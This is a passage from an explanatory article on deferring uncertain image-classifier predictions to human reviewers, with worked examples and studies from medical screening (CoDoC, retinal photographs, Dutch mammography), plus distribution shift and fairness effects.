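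### When reviewers find the same images hard

In a hypothetical example, a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 images, and 300 of those mistakes are among the 1,000 images with the highest variance. If only those 1,000 images go to human reviewers, the other 200 mistakes remain whatever the reviewers do.

| Who decides the flagged images | Mistakes on flagged images | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
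| The classifier | 300 | 500 |
| One reviewer, wrong on 5% | 50 | 250 |
| One reviewer, wrong on 20% | 200 | 400 |
| Majority of three independent reviewers, each wrong on 20% | 104 | 304 |

A hospital's classifier might be wrong on 30% of the images flagged for high variance. If the hospital knows that its reviewers are wrong on 5% of ordinary images, it might expect deferral to halve the total number of mistakes. But if the flagged images are hard for people too, and the reviewers are wrong on 20% of them, deferral removes only a fifth of the mistakes. If they are wrong on more than 30%, deferral adds mistakes.

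A majority vote of three reviewers helps less when some flagged images are much harder than others. If there are two classes and reviewers are wrong 20% of the time on every flagged image, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Suppose instead that reviewers are wrong half the time on 250 ambiguous images and 10% of the time on the other 750. One reviewer still makes 200 mistakes on average. A majority of three makes 125 on the ambiguous images, the same as one reviewer, and about 21 on the rest, which brings the total to 346 instead of 304.

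Most people choose the wrong answer on some images, and on those a panel's majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single reviewer. If 60% of reviewers would get an image wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Reviewers make mistakes on the same images even if they have never spoken to each other.

Some of reviewers' mistakes are closer to random. Cha and Lee, in *Human Uncertainty Inference via Deterministic Ensemble Neural Networks* (2021), showed 64 physicians the same 50 chest X-rays four times and asked each time whether the X-ray was normal. The physicians often gave different answers to the same X-ray. Second and third opinions can average out this kind of inconsistency, but they can't supply a detail that the X-ray doesn't show.

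So different flagged images need different handling. One reviewer is enough for an easily recognised object, such as the magpie photographed from an odd angle. A panel is worthwhile when competent people make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If blur or an obstruction hides the object, someone should take another picture, because more votes on the old one would only measure how ambiguous it is. When nobody can take a better picture, as with a very distant galaxy, reviewers should record "uncertain" or the vote shares, because a forced choice could later enter a training set as if it were a fact.

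Variance can't distinguish between these cases, but the first reviewer often can. The reviewer's screen could offer "need a second opinion", "picture inadequate" and "cannot be decided" alongside the classes, so that only some of the flagged images go to a panel. This doesn't help with images that people disagree about but the networks agree on. On CIFAR-10H, these far outnumber the images that divide both people and networks.

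### Learning to defer

A threshold on the classifier's uncertainty ignores who will review the image. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study systems that also learn about the reviewer's mistakes. They prove that the rule with the fewest total mistakes is to defer to the reviewer when the probability of the most likely class is no higher than the probability that the reviewer is right. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.7 and the reviewer has a 60% chance of being right, the classifier should answer, even though it is quite unsure. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.99, the system should defer, even though the classifier is fairly confident.

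Reviewers also cost money. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes this in the cost of deferral:

cost of deferral = α × (1 if the reviewer is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

α is the cost of a mistake and β is the fee for asking a reviewer. With α set to 1, deferring is worthwhile when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than β. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the reviewer in the invented example who is wrong on 20% of the flagged images only breaks even, preventing 100 mistakes at a cost equal to 100 mistakes. The panel of three prevents 196 mistakes but costs as much as 300. Asking the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same majority and lowers the cost to about 232, which is still more than the 196 mistakes prevented.

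Raghu and colleagues, in earlier work on automation, proposed applying the rule by training a classifier, training a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and comparing the two models' confidence on each image. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this gives the best decisions in principle, but note that the classifier learns without regard to the reviewer. A simple classifier may sacrifice accuracy on images that only it will handle to do better on images that the reviewer would get right anyway. They ran 200 simulations with two groups of data, an expert on one group, and classifiers that could draw only straight boundaries. Their joint training method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the two models separately.

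Their method gives the network one extra output for "defer", so a ten-class network has eleven outputs. Softmax turns these into shares, and training minimises this penalty:

penalty = −log(share of the correct class) − log(share of "defer"), with the second term counted only if the reviewer was right

The network can lower its penalty on a training image by raising the share of the correct class or, if the reviewer was right about that image, the share of "defer". If p(c) is the true probability of class c and q is the probability that the reviewer is right, the penalty is lowest when class c gets a share of p(c)/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). Both have the same denominator, so picking the largest share follows the optimal rule. For example, if cat has a probability of 0.6 and the reviewer is right 80% of the time, cat gets 0.33 and "defer" gets 0.44, so the program defers.

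Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10H with a simulated reviewer, whose answer for each photograph was drawn at random from the votes people had given it. This reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. They trained on the reviewer's answers for half of the 10,000 photographs and tested on the other half. One version of their method also used a model to predict which of the 50,000 photographs without votes the reviewer would have gotten wrong. The table includes the reviewer's accuracy on deferred photographs, which can be calculated from the other three numbers.

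| Method | Coverage | Classifier on kept photographs | Reviewer on deferred photographs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, compared by confidence | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% | 95.1% |
| Joint training, then adjustment on photographs with votes | 60.8% | 98.1% | about 93% | 96.0% |
| Joint training with guessed reviewer mistakes | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% | 96.3% |

The simulated reviewer would have been wrong on about 9% of the photographs the first method deferred, but only about 4% of the rest. These estimates are rough because the method's coverage varied considerably between repetitions, but they are some of the most direct evidence that deferred images are hard for people too. The method is supposed to defer only photographs that the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to get right, so deferring by uncertainty alone might pick even harder ones.

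The first method was also no more accurate than sending every photograph to the reviewer, though it avoided about four fifths of the reviews. The best method was only 1.1 points more accurate than the reviewer and still sent the reviewer nearly half of the photographs. Mozannar and Sontag mention that a carefully trained network of the same type can reach 96.2% on CIFAR-10 alone, which is about as good as their best combination. They deliberately used weaker networks to compare methods. A stronger network would presumably leave less for the reviewer to correct.

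Real reviewers differ from each other, and the same people aren't always on duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extend learning-to-defer methods to these situations.

### Deferral around a finished product

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial diagnostic program because of regulations or because someone else owns it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a system that takes only the output score from the program. It learns from past cases that include the program's score, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis from a later test such as a biopsy.

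For each score, CoDoC estimates how likely the clinicians and the program are to be right, separately for sick and healthy patients. It defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better, after weighting missed diseases against false alarms. The data may include only a few hundred sick patients, in which case many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid choosing a threshold arbitrarily.

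Dvijotham and colleagues tested the deferral rule on old records from British breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. They fit the rule on 12,169 cases, 243 of them with cancer, and tested it on 25,856 women, of whom 414 had cancer within 39 months. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

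| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also cut the readers' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer.

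The results for tuberculosis were less encouraging. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial programs for reading chest X-rays. Dvijotham and colleagues found that no rule for deferring based on the score could have produced a significant improvement for the other two. Presumably those programs' scores gave little indication of which X-rays the clinicians would read better. Google DeepMind (2023), which did much of the work, described the study's medical setting as hypothetical.

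### Early tests on retinal photographs

The best-known early tests of deferral by variance come from screening for diabetic retinopathy. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network with dropout to detect the disease. They ranked test photographs by the standard deviation of the network's predictions across runs, which gives the same order as predictive variance. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing diseased eyes from healthy ones among the photographs that were not deferred. Messidor is a separate collection not used in training.

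| Task and collection | All photographs | 10% deferred | 20% deferred | 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease or worse, main collection | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Moderate disease or worse, main collection | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mild disease or worse, Messidor | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |

For mild disease in the main collection, the network was about 87% accurate overall and about 90% accurate on the photographs it kept when it deferred 20%, so it must have been wrong on about a quarter of the deferred photographs. A doctor who got fewer of those wrong would have improved the result, but no doctor reviewed them for the study.

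Deferring by the entropy of one ordinary run, with dropout off, worked less well than deferring by the standard deviation across dropout runs. In the mild disease task, it was worse than deferring at random when up to about 30% of photographs were deferred. But the entropy of the dropout runs' averaged prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation, so the benefit seems to come from using many runs rather than from measuring how much they vary.

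Leibig and colleagues also asked whether the network deferred cases that would make a doctor hesitate. They had no second opinions, so they looked for patients with one eye labelled diseased and the other healthy. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the deferred photographs came from such patients, compared with about 8% of the others. This measure is indirect, since the two eyes can differ without either being hard to diagnose. The photographs with the highest uncertainty are clearer evidence, because they came mostly from the disease grades on either side of the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", which are probably also the grades that doctors confuse.

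Band and colleagues later compared more methods on a similar collection, with a larger network. They used predictive entropy to choose which photographs to defer, because both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to mistakes. With dropout, accuracy was 90.9% on all photographs and 97.4% on the half with the lowest entropy. An ensemble of three networks did almost as well, with 90.3% and 97.2%, and a single ordinary network reached 88.6% and 95.9%. The single network's entropy was useful too, so the failure that Leibig and colleagues found isn't universal.

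Outside eye screening, *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* also used the variance across dropout runs to estimate how reliable a diagnosis from a tissue slide was.

### Recent cancer screening studies

A Dutch study from 2025 comes closer to testing the whole procedure because it used radiologists' actual readings of the deferred images. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 mammography exams from 15,522 women, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half. The program decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and otherwise the study used two radiologists' readings. Of the uncertainty scores they tried, they chose the entropy of the average cancer score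 for the most suspicious region of the image.

| Result per 1,000 exams | Two radiologists for every exam | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The program decided 38% of the exams alone, which cut the radiologists' workload by about that much. Its AUC was 0.96 on these exams and 0.87 on the others, so entropy did identify the exams on which the program was less reliable. Here deferral neither improved screening accuracy nor noticeably reduced it, but the smaller workload may matter more to screening services that are short of radiologists.

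Model uncertainty and human disagreement differ on some individual exams. RSNA shows two invasive cancers that the program alone would have missed. Its uncertainty was high on both, so the exams would have gone to radiologists, and both radiologists had considered them suspicious. RSNA also shows the only cancer found in the original screening that the hybrid strategy would have missed. The program had low uncertainty on that exam, but the radiologists had disagreed. The first saw nothing abnormal and the second was suspicious, so the clinic called the woman back only after arbitration. One case proves little, but deferral by model uncertainty can't catch images like this one.

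All the exams dated from 2003 to 2018, and Verboom says a prospective trial should come next. In an interview with AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, she added that the numbers probably wouldn't carry over directly to the United States, where usually one radiologist reads each exam, so the program would replace one reading instead of two. Patients may also object, because Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and for about 19% of the women called back, the program alone would have made the decision.

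Other systems divide the work by estimated risk instead of an explicit uncertainty score. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review that predates the Dutch study, describes a simulation in which a program cleared low-risk mammograms, called back women with suspicious ones, and left only moderate risks to radiologists. Workload fell by 62.6% and false alarms by 25.1%. In a yes-or-no task, moderate risk scores also have the highest entropy, so this method is close to deferral by entropy.

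People can also review images chosen for reasons that have little to do with the program's uncertainty. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing liver cancer screening between programs and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists rechecked images that the programs had cleared, and their workload fell by 54.5%.

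*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a system in live use in Britain as part of the GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the program's result, and a third decides when they disagree. A panel of two or three senior readers looks again only if the first readers clear a woman but the program flags her for recall. The panel sees the suspicious regions marked. This extra review can catch a cancer that the first readers missed, but it adds to the human workload.

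*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such arrangements, distinguishes between using a program as an independent second reader, to sort cases, and to show both radiologists its marks as they read. Only sorting needs a threshold of the kind described here, so results for the other two uses don't show that uncertainty scores work.

### New cameras and new patients

A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs from an American collection and tested them on 2,929 photographs from India. The Indian photographs were noisier and came from different patients and equipment. The table divides each test set into the half with lower entropy, which the program would keep, and the half with higher entropy, which it would defer. The error rates for the deferred halves are calculated from the published accuracies.

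| Method and test photographs | Classifier's error rate, kept half | Classifier's error rate, deferred half |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, American | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Dropout, Indian | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| Ensemble, American | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| Ensemble, Indian | 7.6% | 17.4% |

On the American photographs, the deferred half had about six times the error rate of the kept half. On the Indian ones, the dropout network was wrong almost as often when its entropy was low as when it was high, so deferring half of the photographs to doctors would have left nearly half of the mistakes uncorrected. The ensemble did better, but its most certain answers were also unreliable. Its error rate rose to 9.9% when it kept only the 30% of Indian photographs with the lowest entropy.

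A hospital could easily overlook this failure. Before any deferral, the AUC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones (94.0% against 91.4% for dropout), so the networks appeared to have adapted well. The problem appeared only when Band and colleagues measured performance on the photographs that were not deferred. With 70% deferred, the dropout network's AUC on the remaining Indian photographs fell to 65.3%.

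Deferral still works after some changes in the data. When Band and colleagues trained networks without any severe cases and then tested them on severe cases, accuracy rose steadily as they deferred more photographs. With half the photographs deferred, the dropout network made no mistakes on the rest. Deferral also worked when Leibig and colleagues tested it on the Messidor dataset. It is hard to predict which changes will be harmless, so before relying on a threshold, a hospital should have experts label some of its own images and check the error rates above and below it. The hospital should also count how many images exceed the threshold, because one that flagged 20% of images in the old hospital may flag 40% in the new one, twice as many as the reviewers have time for.

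Uncertainty can also fail to identify images of the wrong kind. When Leibig and colleagues gave their retinal network everyday photographs from ImageNet, its uncertainty on many of them was no higher than on retinal photographs. The network was often uncertain about retinal photographs too, because mild disease is hard to distinguish from none. A separate model that learned the network's usual internal representations of retinal photographs was much better at detecting the everyday ones. Such a model can reject unsuitable images before the variance threshold is applied.

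### Unequal results across patients

Deferral can treat groups of patients differently even if the threshold is the same for everyone. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so their exams would more often have been read by two radiologists instead of by the program alone. That may be appropriate if the program is less reliable for dense breasts. A group for which the program is often wrong but rarely uncertain is a more serious problem, because reviewers would seldom see those patients' images.

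Mehta and colleagues looked for this problem in skin lesion classifiers by comparing patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. They removed high-entropy images and measured how the accuracy gap between the two groups changed. With ordinary training, the gap was large at first and narrowed as they removed more images. The network was less accurate for one group, but its uncertainty reflected that, so deferral would have helped reduce the gap.

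Mehta and colleagues also tried a common remedy for unequal accuracy, training with equal numbers of images from each age group. The initial gap was smaller, but overall accuracy was lower and the gap widened as they removed uncertain images. For rare conditions such as dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, removing uncertain images even made the network less accurate on the remaining images of one group. A hospital that checked fairness only before adding deferral would have chosen the balanced network, and its patients might have been treated less equally than with the ordinary network.

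Reviewers may not correct such differences either. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of Twitter posts, with reviewers who were equally accurate on posts in African-American English and on other posts. They measured how much the rate of harmless posts flagged as hateful or offensive differed between the two groups. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the reviewers alone, but 0.449 when the system assigned each post by comparing their confidence. Combining two decision-makers can thus be less fair than using either one alone. Engineers need to measure the combined system's error rates in each group, using the actual reviewers' answers on the deferred cases.
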